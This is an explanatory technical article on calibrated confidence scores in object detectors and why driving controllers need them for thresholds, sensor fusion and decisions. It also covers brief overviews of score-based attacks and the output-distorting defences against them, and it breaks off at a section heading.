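# Why a controller needs calibrated confidence from an object detector, and what output-distorting defences do to it

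## What a detector reports and what a controller does with it

An object detector is a program that finds the objects in an image and names each one. It returns a list of detections, each with a rectangle around the object (the bounding box), a class such as "pedestrian" or "stop sign", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. In a self-driving car or a robot, the controller is the component that receives these detections, directly or through tracking and sensor fusion, and chooses an action.

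The score matters to the controller because detectors make mistakes. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write that a car whose detector cannot confidently tell whether an obstacle lies ahead should rely more on its other sensors for braking. This only works if a low score means a high chance of error, and in many neural networks the scores are a poor guide to the chance of error. Some defences against attackers also deliberately alter the scores a model reports, while leaving its predicted class unchanged.

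### From camera frame to brake command

When a car's front camera captures a pedestrian about to step off the kerb, the detector starts with far more boxes than there are objects in the frame. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced YOLO, a detector that lays a 7 by 7 grid over the image and predicts two boxes per cell. Each of the 98 boxes has its own confidence, and each cell has one set of class probabilities. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions and then classifies them, and the implementation examined in *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (Huseljic, Herde and colleagues, 2022) starts with 1,000 predictions. DETR, which uses a transformer, always outputs 100. Most of these boxes contain no object, so Faster R-CNN and DETR have an extra "background" class for them.

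Software first uses the score to shorten the list of predictions. The Faster R-CNN pipeline deletes every prediction whose highest probability falls below a cut-off. It then applies non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box among those that overlap heavily and deletes the others as duplicates. Finally, it keeps a fixed number of the top-scoring boxes that remain. Other implementations order these steps differently. All three steps depend on the score and happen before the controller receives anything. If the pedestrian scores 0.45 and the cut-off is 0.5, the controller gets no indication that anyone is at the kerb. DETR learns during training to avoid duplicates and skips the suppression step, though a car would still need some rule for discarding its empty boxes.

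Choosing the cut-off is therefore already a safety decision. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses two studies that tune a separate cut-off for each class once, on data like the training data, and then keep those values in different conditions. Neither method can guarantee a miss rate in the new conditions. In one of the studies, by Oksuz and colleagues, a detector was trained on one set of street images and tested on another, and its errors at the chosen cut-off were mostly missed objects.

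The tracker then links detections from successive frames into one moving object. It may use the score to decide whether a box should start a new track or continue an old one, so a pedestrian whose score fluctuates around the limit can produce a broken track. By this stage, "the score" may also refer to several different quantities. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) uses separate symbols for the detector's raw output, its confidence and the corrected confidence, and distinguishes the detector's position estimate from the tracker's.

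Sensor fusion combines the camera's evidence with that of lidar, radar or other vehicles. In *UNCAP* (2025), a planning method for cooperating cars, the vehicles send each other class confidences for each object, and when two of them detect the same object, the method combines their confidences into one probability. Fusion can compound errors in the scores. Suppose two sensors each report 0.9 for the pedestrian, their mistakes are independent, and a pedestrian was as likely as not before either report. Multiplying the two odds of 9 to 1 gives 81 to 1, a probability of about 0.99. If each score should have been 0.6, the correct combined odds are 2.25 to 1, a probability of about 0.69.

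The planner predicts where everything will move and picks a path. A simple planner treats the surviving boxes as facts, while others also take the uncertainty as an input. *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (2026) describes a system for two cars meeting at an intersection. The system carries uncertainty about intentions, forecasts and positions from perception through to planning, turns it into collision probabilities, and uses those to construct a region in which the car can move safely. Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* that such planners may be sensitive to wrong probabilities upstream, though how much this matters in practice has to be tested.

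A controller can use the detector's score in two ways when deciding whether to brake or slow down. One is to vary the action with the score. The racing car in *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) has a classifier that predicts the curvature of the track ahead. If the classifier predicts a hard left but is very uncertain, the controller scales down the requested speed until the prediction becomes more certain.

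The other way is to compare the number with a fixed limit. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) checks whether the score for a stop sign has reached 0.75 by the time the car is 25.55 metres away, its stopping distance. In one scenario the average score at that point was about 0.05, so the car would have learned of the sign too late. A limit like this ignores most changes in the score, since 0.80 and 0.99 lead to the same action, but a small change near 0.75 flips the decision. (Whether 0.75 is a sensible place for it depends on the action threshold, the probability above which acting has a lower expected cost than not acting.)

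A confidence limit also needs a fallback for when confidence falls below it. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report on safety arguments for autonomous systems, consider a vehicle that slows down and stops when its confidence is low. They note that a model that is never certain makes no confident mistakes, so a car that depends on it is very safe but hardly moves.

### Where the number comes from

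A classification network first produces one raw score per class, the logit, which can be any real number. Two functions commonly turn logits into numbers between 0 and 1. The softmax makes the classes compete. For logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ it gives class $k$ the value

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}},$$

and the values add up to 1. If the box around our pedestrian has logits of 4 for "pedestrian", 2 for "cyclist" and 1 for "background", the softmax returns 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The margin, the difference between the highest and second-highest logit, is 2. The sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, treats every class as a separate yes-or-no question. It would give "pedestrian" 0.98 and "cyclist" 0.88 from the same logits, with no requirement that the two add up to anything. So the same raw evidence can come out as 0.84 or as 0.98 depending on a design choice, and nothing in either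 formula makes the result a true probability.

YOLO's score has a further complication, because it covers the position of the box as well as its content. Redmon and colleagues defined a box's confidence as

$$\Pr(\text{Object}) \times \text{IOU},$$

where IOU (intersection over union) is the area that the predicted box shares with the true box, divided by the area that the two cover together. When the detector runs, it multiplies this by the class probability. Bloomfield and colleagues spell out the ambiguity. A confidence of 50% might mean an even chance that an object is there, with a perfect box if it is. It might also mean that an object is certainly there and the box fits badly. In practice it is probably some mixture, and the controller has no way to separate the two parts. I would expect a car to need different responses to them: the first calls for another look at whether anything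 is there, the second for a wider berth.

The overlap term doesn't distinguish errors in size from errors in position. A box 41% too large in both dimensions has an IOU of 0.5, and so does a box of the right size shifted by 18% of its width and height.

YOLO's training moves the confidence score further from its definition. Most grid cells are empty, and their errors could push all confidence scores towards zero, so Redmon and colleagues gave confidence errors on boxes without objects half the weight of those on boxes with objects. If a box has an object half the time and fits it perfectly whenever it does, the definition gives a score of 0.5. But the output $C$ that minimises the weighted squared error, $0.5(1-C)^2 + 0.5 \times 0.5\,C^2$, is 0.67.

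Some detectors, such as Faster R-CNN and DETR, report class probabilities without multiplying in the overlap. But you still have to choose how much a predicted box must overlap the true box to count as correct before you can measure how often a score of 0.8 is right.

### Calibration

That question, how often a given score is right, is the subject of calibration. A model is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its frequency of success: of the predictions made at 0.8, 80% are correct. Guo and colleagues write the condition as

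$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1],$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence.

Accuracy and calibration are separate properties. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) gives the example of ten predictions at 0.7 confidence, seven of which are correct. The model is perfectly calibrated on that set even though it is wrong three times in ten. Conversely, a model that is right 95% of the time but always reports 1.0 is accurate and miscalibrated. The two can also move in opposite directions. When Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, its test error fell from 29% to 27% late in training while the quality of its probabilities got worse.

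Calibration also does not cover objects that the detector never reports. A missed pedestrian has no score to check, so a detector can be well calibrated on the objects it reports and still be dangerous because it misses others.

The usual summary measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

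$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Suppose a detector reports ten objects at 0.9, of which six are correct, and ten at 0.3, of which three are correct. The first bin has a gap of 0.3 and the second has none:

$$\text{ECE} = \tfrac{10}{20}\,|0.6 - 0.9| + \tfrac{10}{20}\,|0.3 - 0.3| = 0.15.$$

An ECE of 0.15 understates the error for a controller that acts only above 0.5. Every detection it acts on comes from the bin where the gap is 0.3, and including the other bin halves the average. The ECE also drops the sign of the error, so overconfidence (six out of ten correct at 0.9) counts the same as underconfidence (nine out of ten correct at 0.6).

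Accuracy is often impossible to compute for a detector, because an image has no natural count of correct "nothing here" answers. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey of safety methods for neural networks, describes the common substitute, precision, which is the share of reported boxes that match a real object. D-ECE, the detection version of expected calibration error, uses precision in place of accuracy.

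A model is overconfident when its scores are higher than its success rate, as in the 0.9 bin above, and underconfident when they are lower. An overconfident detector can make a car brake hard for a shadow, while an underconfident one can keep a real pedestrian's score below the limit for too long. One detector can have both problems. The driving detector in *Can We Trust You?* (2019) was overconfident at classification scores below 0.7 and underconfident above 0.7.

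The most popular repair, temperature scaling, divides all logits by one constant $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. Engineers choose the $T$ that makes the correct answers on held-out data as probable as possible, then leave it fixed. A $T$ above 1 softens the scores and a $T$ below 1 sharpens them. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted class never changes. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling cut the ECE of the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%, and that of a 152-layer network on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, from 5.48% to 1.86%. More flexible methods often did worse. These figures are for networks of 2017, and Lane notes that some newer architectures are among the best calibrated.

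Temperature scaling has two limitations in driving. Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out data and the data in use come from the same distribution, and fog or an unfamiliar city breaks that assumption. A single temperature also moves every top score in the same direction, so it cannot correct a detector that is overconfident in one range of scores and underconfident in another.

Temperature scaling can also change whether a controller brakes without changing the label. Dividing the pedestrian's logits of 4, 2 and 1 by $T = 2$ lowers the top score from 0.84 to 0.63, but the class is still "pedestrian". A controller that brakes only when the score is above a limit of 0.75 would no longer brake after this correction, unless someone also lowers the limit.

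### Three attacks that use the same number

Anyone who can send inputs to a model and see its scores can learn more than the predicted class. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists three relevant attacks in its taxonomy.

Model extraction means copying a model by training another one on its answers to queries. Full scores make this easier because each answer shows how the model ranks all the classes. Houben and colleagues explain that a copy can learn from such soft outputs by distillation, the standard technique for training a small "student" network on the outputs of a larger one.

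Membership inference means working out from a model's output whether a given example was in its training data. Models tend to fit the examples they trained on more closely than new ones, and detailed scores expose the difference. One of the simplest attacks that NIST describes checks whether the model's error on an example is below a fixed value.

A score-based query attack uses the scores a model returns to search for a small input change that causes an error. The attacker tries a change, keeps it if it narrows the margin between the correct class and the next highest, and repeats until another class scores highest. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) report in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* that such attacks can succeed with dozens of queries, while attacks that use only the label need thousands.

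Hiding the scores would make all three attacks harder, although some membership inference and query attacks need only the label. It would also deprive legitimate users of the scores. An output-distorting defence is a compromise that still reports probabilities but changes them so that an attacker learns less. Many of these defences are label-preserving, which means they never change which class has the highest score. The defence in *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026), for example, adjusts only the gap between the top two scores.

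Preserving the label constrains the confidence only loosely. With three classes, a label-preserving defence could in principle report any confidence from just over 0.33 to just under 1 for our pedestrian. A controller with a limit of 0.75 would brake at one end of that range and drive on at the other, though real defences usually allow a much narrower range.

People who work on these defences disagree about whether a defence is harmless if it changes the scores but not the label. *To Trust or Not To Trust Prediction Scores for Membership Inference Attacks* (2021) finds a trade-off between calibration and defence, because calibration makes scores more informative and the defences work by making them less so. One of its experiments used temperature scaling as the defence, flattening the scores until the ECE reached 51%. Chen and colleagues report the opposite for query attacks, with a single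 module that both misleads the attacker and improves calibration. A third view is that a controller can manage without true probabilities, in which case some distortion may not matter. Chen's and Fu's experiments used image classifiers, where the label is most of what a user wants. In a detector, the score also decides whether an object appears in the output, so applying their results to a car is an inference.

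## The case that the controller needs true probabilities

Braking for an object that isn't there does some harm, and driving on towards one that is there usually does much more. To choose well, a controller has to weight each harm by its probability. The class label doesn't include that probability, so the controller needs a confidence score that is a true probability.

### The action threshold

Suppose the detector reports a possible pedestrian and the car can either brake or drive on. Let $p$ be the true probability that someone is there, $C_{\text{false}}$ the cost of braking for nothing and $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of driving on when someone is there. If correct decisions cost nothing, braking has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$ and driving on has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Braking is cheaper when

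$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

The right-hand side is the action threshold. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) gives the same kind of rule for any yes-or-no decision, which is to act when the true probability, given the score, reaches a limit that reflects how tolerable false alarms are relative to misses.

If a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a miss has a loss of 9, the controller should brake when the probability of a pedestrian is above 0.10. If the true probability is 0.15 but the detector reports 0.05, the controller drives on, with an expected loss of 0.15 × 9 = 1.35. Braking would have had an expected loss of 0.85 × 1 = 0.85. The detector's label is "pedestrian" at either probability, so the error in the probability alone adds 0.50 to the expected loss.

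When the reported and true probabilities fall on opposite sides of a threshold $t$, the extra cost is $(C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}})\,|p - t|$. It depends on how far the true probability $p$ is from $t$, not on the size of the error in the score. Reporting 0.95 for the same object would be a much larger error than reporting 0.05, but it would add no cost because the car should brake anyway.

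When a miss is much worse than needless braking, the threshold for braking is low, so some common settings may be too high. A detector that deletes every box below 0.5 withholds objects scored between 0.10 and 0.5 from the controller, even though the car should brake for all of them under these costs. The limit of 0.75 for stop signs in the previous section would minimise expected cost only if a needless stop were three times as bad as running the sign.

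Engineers can retune the threshold to compensate for a miscalibrated detector, but the right threshold changes from moment to moment with the harm of a miss and of needless braking. If the detector always reports 0.05 when the true probability is 0.15, a lower threshold restores the right decision for one set of harms. At walking pace, a miss might be 3 times as bad as needless braking instead of 9 times, which moves the threshold to 0.25. On a fast road it might be 99 times as bad, which moves the threshold to 0.01. A lorry close behind makes needless braking worse. With true probabilities, the controller can compute each new threshold from the harms alone. Without them, engineers have to find out what probability the score corresponds to near every threshold the car might use, which amounts to calibrating the detector.

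### Combining sensors and frames

Most driving systems combine several scores before they act. If the sensors make independent errors, Bayes' rule gives the combined odds as

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = O_0 \prod_i \frac{o_i}{O_0},$$

where $o_i$ is the odds from sensor $i$ and $O_0$ is the prior odds, the odds before any sensor has reported. With even prior odds ($O_0 = 1$), this reduces to multiplying the sensors' odds, as in the earlier example of two sensors at 0.9.

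Suppose the camera gives a pedestrian a probability of 0.9 and the radar gives 0.3. The odds are 9 to 1 and 3 to 7, and multiplying them gives combined odds of 3.86, or a probability of 0.79. If the camera's 0.9 should have been 0.7, the combined odds are exactly 1 and the probability is 0.50. The camera's odds were too high by a factor of 3.86, so the combined odds are too high by the same factor, even if the radar is perfectly calibrated.

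With a threshold of 0.10, the car brakes in either case. But at lower scores, the same kind of error changes the decision. Suppose the camera reports 0.1 when it should report 0.3, and the radar again reports 0.3. The combined probability is then 0.05 instead of 0.16, and the car drives on when it should brake.

The combined probability also depends on the prior. If only one candidate box in ten contains a pedestrian, the prior odds are 1 to 9, and the camera's 0.9 and the radar's 0.3 combine to 0.97. The radar's 0.3 is now evidence for a pedestrian because it is above the prior of 0.1, whereas it was evidence against one when the prior was 0.5. A fusion system therefore has to account for the prior already included in each score. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Corbière, 2022) calls well-calibrated probabilities one key to good fusion of this kind.

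Errors compound in the same way over time. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti, 2026) describes a filter that predicts whether a highway driver is about to change lanes. At each video frame, the filter takes its previous probabilities, allows for the chance that the driver's intention has changed, multiplies by the evidence from the new frame and rescales the results to add up to 1. One version gets its evidence from an ordinary classifier. It divides the classifier's probability for each intention by that intention's share of the training data, so that it doesn't count the prior again at every frame.

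In the simplest case, the object doesn't change, the prior is even and the frames are independent. Three frames at 0.7 confidence then combine to 0.93, and three at 0.6 combine to 0.77. After ten frames, or a third of a second at 30 frames per second, the chance that nothing is there is about 1 in 4,800 at a steady 0.7 and about 1 in 59 at a steady 0.6. A difference of 0.1 in each frame therefore changes that chance by a factor of about 80.

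The error does more harm when it puts the reported confidence on the wrong side of the prior. If the detector reports 0.45 when the true probability is 0.55, each frame counts slightly against the object instead of slightly in its favour. After ten frames the system gives the object a probability of 0.12, when the correct answer is 0.88.

Successive frames are not independent, though. They show the same person in the same light, behind the same parked car, and whatever misled the detector in one frame will probably mislead it in the next. If three frames were exact copies, they would hold no more evidence than one, and the correct probability would still be 0.7. For real footage, the correct probability usually lies between 0.7 and 0.93, so a system that multiplies the odds as if frames were independent becomes overconfident even when every score is right. Kılınç and colleagues acknowledge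 that their independence assumption holds only approximately.

A traffic-sign experiment shows how an error-rate guarantee can fail on video. Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2021), in *Improving Prediction Confidence in Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, built a classifier that outputs a set of possible signs, meant to leave out the true sign at most 1.7% of the time. It met that target exactly on images drawn at random. On complete video sequences the error rate was 5.6%, with more mistakes in the early frames, where the sign is far away and blurred. Some of the gap may come from the test design, because the random images may include frames from the same videos as the training images, which would make them easier to classify.

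One remedy is to calibrate the combined probability instead of each frame's score. Kılınç and colleagues did this with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from scores to observed frequencies. It cut the ECE of their better model's filtered lane-change probability from 5.6% to 2.2%, with no loss of accuracy. Before the correction, the error was much larger than the 5.6% average at predicted probabilities between 0.2 and 0.4, where drivers changed lanes far more often than the model predicted. A controller with a low action threshold makes its decisions in or near that range.

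Only the number that the controller compares with its threshold has to be a true probability. If a fusion system or a filter sits between the detector and the controller, calibrating the detector helps but doesn't guarantee that this number is right.

### Deferring and weighting

A controller can also ask for more evidence before it acts. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, treats deferring to a person or to a larger model as another action with its own penalty.

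Suppose a second look with another sensor incurs a loss of 0.3 from delay and always settles the question. With the losses of 1 and 9, looking again has a lower expected loss than driving on when $9p > 0.3$, and a lower one than braking when $1 - p > 0.3$. The controller should therefore look again whenever $p$ is between about 0.03 and 0.70. If the detector reports 0.02 for an object with a true probability of 0.15, the car drives on with an expected loss of 1.35, instead of 0.30 for a second look. The wrong score adds 1.05 to the expected loss, about twice what it added when the car could only brake or drive on.

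Boursinos and Koutsoukos's system kept taking new frames until it produced the same single answer several times in a row. Requiring longer runs of agreement reduced errors at most settings but delayed the decision, and at the strictest settings the system never reached one.

Corbière connects deferral with the fatal Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016, where the vision system mistook the white side of a lorry for bright sky. He argues that a system which assigned high uncertainty to its errors could have raised an alarm or handed control back to the driver. That is reasonable, but calibration alone doesn't guarantee that each error gets high uncertainty. A calibrated model is still wrong in 5% of the cases where its confidence is 0.95, and the score doesn't distinguish those cases from the correct ones.

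A braking controller needs the probability of each relevant class to be right, but the usual definition of calibration covers only the most likely class. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) shows that this definition is exactly what a decision-maker needs to choose between naming a class and saying "I don't know". The proof assumes that every wrong answer is equally bad, which isn't true for a car. Mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist may matter little, while mistaking one for background can be fatal. With a braking threshold of 0.10, the decision also often depends on a score other than the highest. If a box has 0.85 for "background" and 0.15 for "pedestrian", the usual definition covers only the 0.85, but the braking decision depends on the 0.15.

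A controller can also use confidence to weight two competing estimates. OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, used to steer this way. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (Jiao, Liang and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that output the left and right lane lines, a confidence for each line, and a predicted path based partly on earlier frames, and a planner that averaged the lines and the path using the confidence scores as weights. As confidence in the lines fell, the car relied more on the predicted path.

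In a simplified version with a single weight, suppose the lane lines put the centre of the lane at 0 and the predicted path runs 60 cm to the left. With a weight of 0.9 on the lane lines, the car aims 6 cm to the left. With a weight of 0.3, it aims 42 cm to the left. The detected lines haven't moved, so the change in confidence alone shifts the car's target by 36 cm.

Whether that shift is right depends on how reliable both estimates are. Jiao and colleagues point out that an attacker who lowers the confidence in the lane lines and also bends the predicted path can pull the car off course. A low lane score means the lines are unreliable, not that the path is any better, so a sensible weighting needs a measure of reliability for both.

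OpenPilot no longer steers by this average. In 2021 its developer, comma, began shipping models that make no reference to lane lines, according to *openpilot 0.11*. *openpilot 0.9.7* says the network has directly predicted how sharply the car should turn since version 0.9.6. Speed control changed more slowly, and *openpilot 0.10*, from 2025, notes that the "Chill" mode still used a conventional rule for following the car ahead. An end-to-end network may still represent uncertainty internally, but it has no separate lane score to calibrate or distort. The case for true probabilities therefore applies most directly to systems that pass explicit scores between components.

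### What calibration guarantees

The examples so far compare a score with the true probability for a single object. Calibration is a weaker property, because it only requires the score to match the average true probability over all objects with that score, but it still gives a decision-maker a guarantee.

By definition, 15% of the detections that a calibrated detector reports at 0.15 are real. If the controller brakes for all of them, its average loss is 0.85, and if it drives on every time, its average loss is 1.35. It would compute the same losses by treating 0.15 as the true probability, so it picks the better action for the group. The same holds at every other score. Simeone proves more generally that acting on a calibrated prediction at face value is the best policy for anyone who sees only the prediction. The proof is for an agent that wants the best average result. A risk-averse agent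 can do without probabilities if it has a suitable set of possible states that contains the true one often enough.

Zhao and colleagues turn this into a definition called decision calibration. The idea is that errors in a prediction matter only if they could lead to a different decision. For a set of cost functions $\ell$ and decision rules $\delta$, they require

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(\hat{Y}, \delta(\hat{p}(X)))\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(Y, \delta(\hat{p}(X)))\bigr],$$

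where $X$ is the input, $\hat{p}(X)$ the predicted probabilities, $\hat{Y}$ an outcome drawn from those probabilities and $Y$ the true outcome. The left side is the average cost that the decision-maker can compute in advance, and the right side is the cost it actually pays.

This guarantees that the decision-maker can't do better by switching to a rule designed for another cost function in the set, and that it can calculate its average cost beforehand. The second guarantee matters to anyone who has to argue that a car is safe. In the first example, the controller received a score of 0.05 and would have put the expected cost of driving on at 0.45. The true figure was 1.35, three times as high.

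Decision calibration is also easier to achieve than full calibration. Full calibration requires checking every combination of predicted probabilities, and the data needed for that grows exponentially with the number of classes. Zhao and colleagues show that decision calibration needs a manageable amount of data if the decision-maker has only a limited number of actions, as a car does when choosing between braking, slowing and driving on. Their correction improved decisions on skin-lesion images and on ImageNet photographs. Both are classification tasks, so extending the result to detectors is an inference.

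Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) state in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* that predictions are calibrated if and only if nobody who takes them at face value has swap regret. Swap regret is what a decision-maker could have gained, in hindsight, by consistently replacing one action with another, such as braking every time it had driven on. So if a detector is miscalibrated, a controller that trusts it will make worse decisions than necessary for some way of weighing the possible outcomes.

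Whether miscalibration harms a controller depends on the controller's threshold. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, give the example of a forecaster who says 0.4 when the true frequency is 0.2, and 0.6 when it is 0.8. The ECE is 0.2, but someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 0.5 loses nothing, because each forecast is on the same side of 0.5 as the truth. A controller that loses 3 for a false alarm and 7 for a miss has a threshold of 0.3. If it uses the same forecasts, it acts on every forecast of 0.4, with an average loss of 2.4, when not acting would have lost 1.4. A supplier that sells one detector to many carmakers can't know which thresholds their controllers use.

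Hu and Wu therefore propose the calibration decision loss (CDL), the most that any decision-maker could lose on average by trusting the predictions, with payoffs scaled between 0 and 1. They prove that

$$\text{ECE}^2 \le \text{CDL} \le 2\,\text{ECE}.$$

A detector with an ECE of 0.05 has a CDL between 0.0025 and 0.10. A low ECE caps the damage, but the range is too wide to estimate the damage well from the ECE alone.

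Nobody can estimate the CDL reliably from a finite test set. If every prediction in the set is a slightly different number, a rule chosen in hindsight can match each one to its own outcome, so even a perfectly calibrated predictor looks bad. Bairaktari and colleagues give an example in which the measured loss never falls below 1/9, however large the sample. They propose a new measure for decision-makers who, roughly speaking, round the predictions before acting on them. A controller would then treat 0.151 and 0.153 as the same score, which seems a small concession for a guarantee that engineers can test.

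According to *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025), many weaker forms of calibration guarantee only that replacing actions by a fixed rule would not have helped, so a different way of using the forecasts might still have done better. The paper shows that decision calibration restores the full guarantee for a decision-maker who prepares for the worst case.

Even a fully calibrated detector can give uninformative scores. Simeone's example is a predictor that ignores its input and always reports the overall frequency. Suppose half of the objects ahead have a true probability of 0.01 and half have 0.29. A detector that reports 0.15 for all of them is perfectly calibrated, and with costs of 1 and 9 the car always brakes, at an average cost of 0.85. If the detector tells the two groups apart, the car can drive on in the first and brake in the second, which lowers the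 average cost to 0.40. The benefit depends on the threshold. At 0.5, the car would drive on in both groups, so telling them apart would not help. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) likewise states formally that calibrated predictions need not be equally useful to every decision-maker.

### Calibrated on average, wrong at the decision

The guarantees also assume that the decision depends only on the prediction. Zhao and colleagues exclude decision rules that use the input directly, and they assume that the loss doesn't depend on the input. Neither assumption holds for a car. Its planner uses the object's position and the car's speed to decide what to do, and both affect the loss from a miss.

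This matters because the planner makes braking decisions for only some detections. Suppose a detector reports 1,000 objects at 0.05 and 50 are real, so it is perfectly calibrated at that score. Only 100 of the detections are in the car's path, and 20 of those are real. The controller receives 0.05 for each and drives on, with an average loss of 0.20 × 9 = 1.8. The average loss from braking would have been 0.8. The other 900 detections include 30 real objects, which brings the overall fraction of real objects back to 5%, but none of those detections required a braking decision.

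Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Funnel*, give a formula for this effect. Let $S$ be the score, $Y$ the outcome (1 if the object is real, 0 if not) and $R = Y - S$ the error. Let $A = 1$ mark the cases that reach the decision, and let $B$ be a group of cases with similar scores. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid A=1, B] = \mathbb{E}[R \mid B] + \frac{\text{Cov}(R, A \mid B)}{\Pr(A=1 \mid B)}.$$

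The first term on the right is the detector's own calibration error, which is zero in the example. The second is the error that selection adds. Here the covariance is 0.015 and the share of cases selected is 0.1, so the true frequency among the selected cases is 0.20, which is 0.15 above the score.

The second term is zero if selection depends only on the score and chance, so a perfectly calibrated score stays calibrated after a simple confidence cut-off. It can lose calibration when selection also uses other information that helps to predict the outcome. In a driving system, non-maximum suppression uses the overlap between boxes, the tracker uses motion and the planner uses position, so each of them could have this effect.

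Somani and colleagues measured the effect in an advertising system at Microsoft. A model scored how relevant each advertisement was to a search, filters removed some, and the rest went to an auction. In the two regions they studied, the ECE was 1.56% and 1.85% at the model's output but 7.84% and 8.09% just before the auction. The model hadn't changed, and almost all of the increase came from selection among advertisements with similar scores. They made no comparable measurement for a detector, so the size of the effect in a car is unknown.

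Their remedy was to fit the correction to the cases that reach the decision. This cut the error before the auction to 3.14% and 2.34%. A carmaker could try the same, but it would be harder because a car rarely faces a close call about braking for a pedestrian, whereas the advertising team had about 500,000 labelled examples from a single week. Engineers would also have to refit the correction whenever they changed the planner, because a different planner would bring different cases to the decision.

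## The case that the controller can do without them

Keeping a detector's probabilities calibrated takes labelled data and repeated refitting, so a controller that didn't need calibrated probabilities would save a lot of effort. One argument for such a controller is that it needs only a ranking of detections by how likely they are to be real, because engineers can find a good threshold by trial. Another is that the controller should receive a bound with a guarantee instead of a single probability.

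### Order and a retuned threshold

Suppose a defence replaces every score $s$ with $g(s)$, where $g$ is strictly increasing, so that a higher score always stays higher. Then for any threshold $t$,

$$s > t \iff g(s) > g(t).$$

Because $g$ is strictly increasing, a score $s$ exceeds the threshold $t$ exactly when $g(s)$ exceeds $g(t)$. A controller that moves its threshold from $t$ to $g(t)$ therefore brakes for the same objects as before. For example, squaring turns scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 into 0.81, 0.25 and 0.09. A threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.16, and the same two objects pass.

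The earlier stages of the pipeline also still work. Non-maximum suppression keeps the same box from each overlapping group, and the same boxes rank at the top of the list. The detector's cut-off and any limits in the tracker have to be adjusted along with the controller's threshold. A controller that varies its action with the score, like the racing car that slows down when confidence is low, can first recover the original score by applying the inverse of $g$.

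Engineers can set a single threshold without knowing $g$ or estimating any probabilities. They can collect labelled driving data, try different thresholds and keep the one with the lowest total loss.

### Why the standard metric ignores calibration

Most detector benchmarks also reward order alone. Their standard metric is average precision (AP), which Gilg, Teepe and colleagues (2021), in *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector*, set out step by step. The calculation takes all detections of one class and sorts them from the highest score to the lowest. A detection counts as correct if it overlaps a real object enough and has the highest score among the detections that do. After the first $i$ detections, precision is the share of them that are correct, and recall is the share of all real objects found so far. Then

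$$\text{AP} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{Prec}(i)\,\Delta\text{Rec}(i),$$

where $\Delta\text{Rec}(i)$ is the increase in recall from detection $i$. Mean average precision (mAP) averages this over all classes and over a range of required overlaps, from an IOU of 0.50 to 0.95.

Suppose an image set contains two real pedestrians and a detector returns three detections, scored 0.9 (correct), 0.8 (wrong) and 0.7 (correct). The AP is $1 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac23 \times \tfrac12 = 0.83$. Dividing every score by ten leaves the AP at 0.83, because AP uses the scores only to rank the detections. If the wrong detection is ranked first, the AP falls to 0.58.

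A detector can therefore lead a benchmark even when its confidence scores are far from true probabilities. AP also treats each class separately, so it doesn't measure whether 0.6 for "pedestrian" means the same as 0.6 for "cyclist".

Gilg and colleagues prove that the expected AP is highest when the scores put detections in order of their true probability of being correct, assuming that the detections succeed or fail independently. One way to see this is to compare two neighbours in the list, at places $i$ and $i+1$, with true probabilities $a$ and $b$. Let $S$ be the expected number of correct detections above them and $G$ the number of real objects. Putting the detection with probability $a$ first, instead of the other one, changes the expected AP by

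$$\frac{(a-b)(S+1)}{G}\left(\frac{1}{i}-\frac{1}{i+1}\right),$$

which is positive whenever $a > b$. Swapping neighbours until the list is in order of true probability therefore never lowers the expected AP.

### When box size spoils the order

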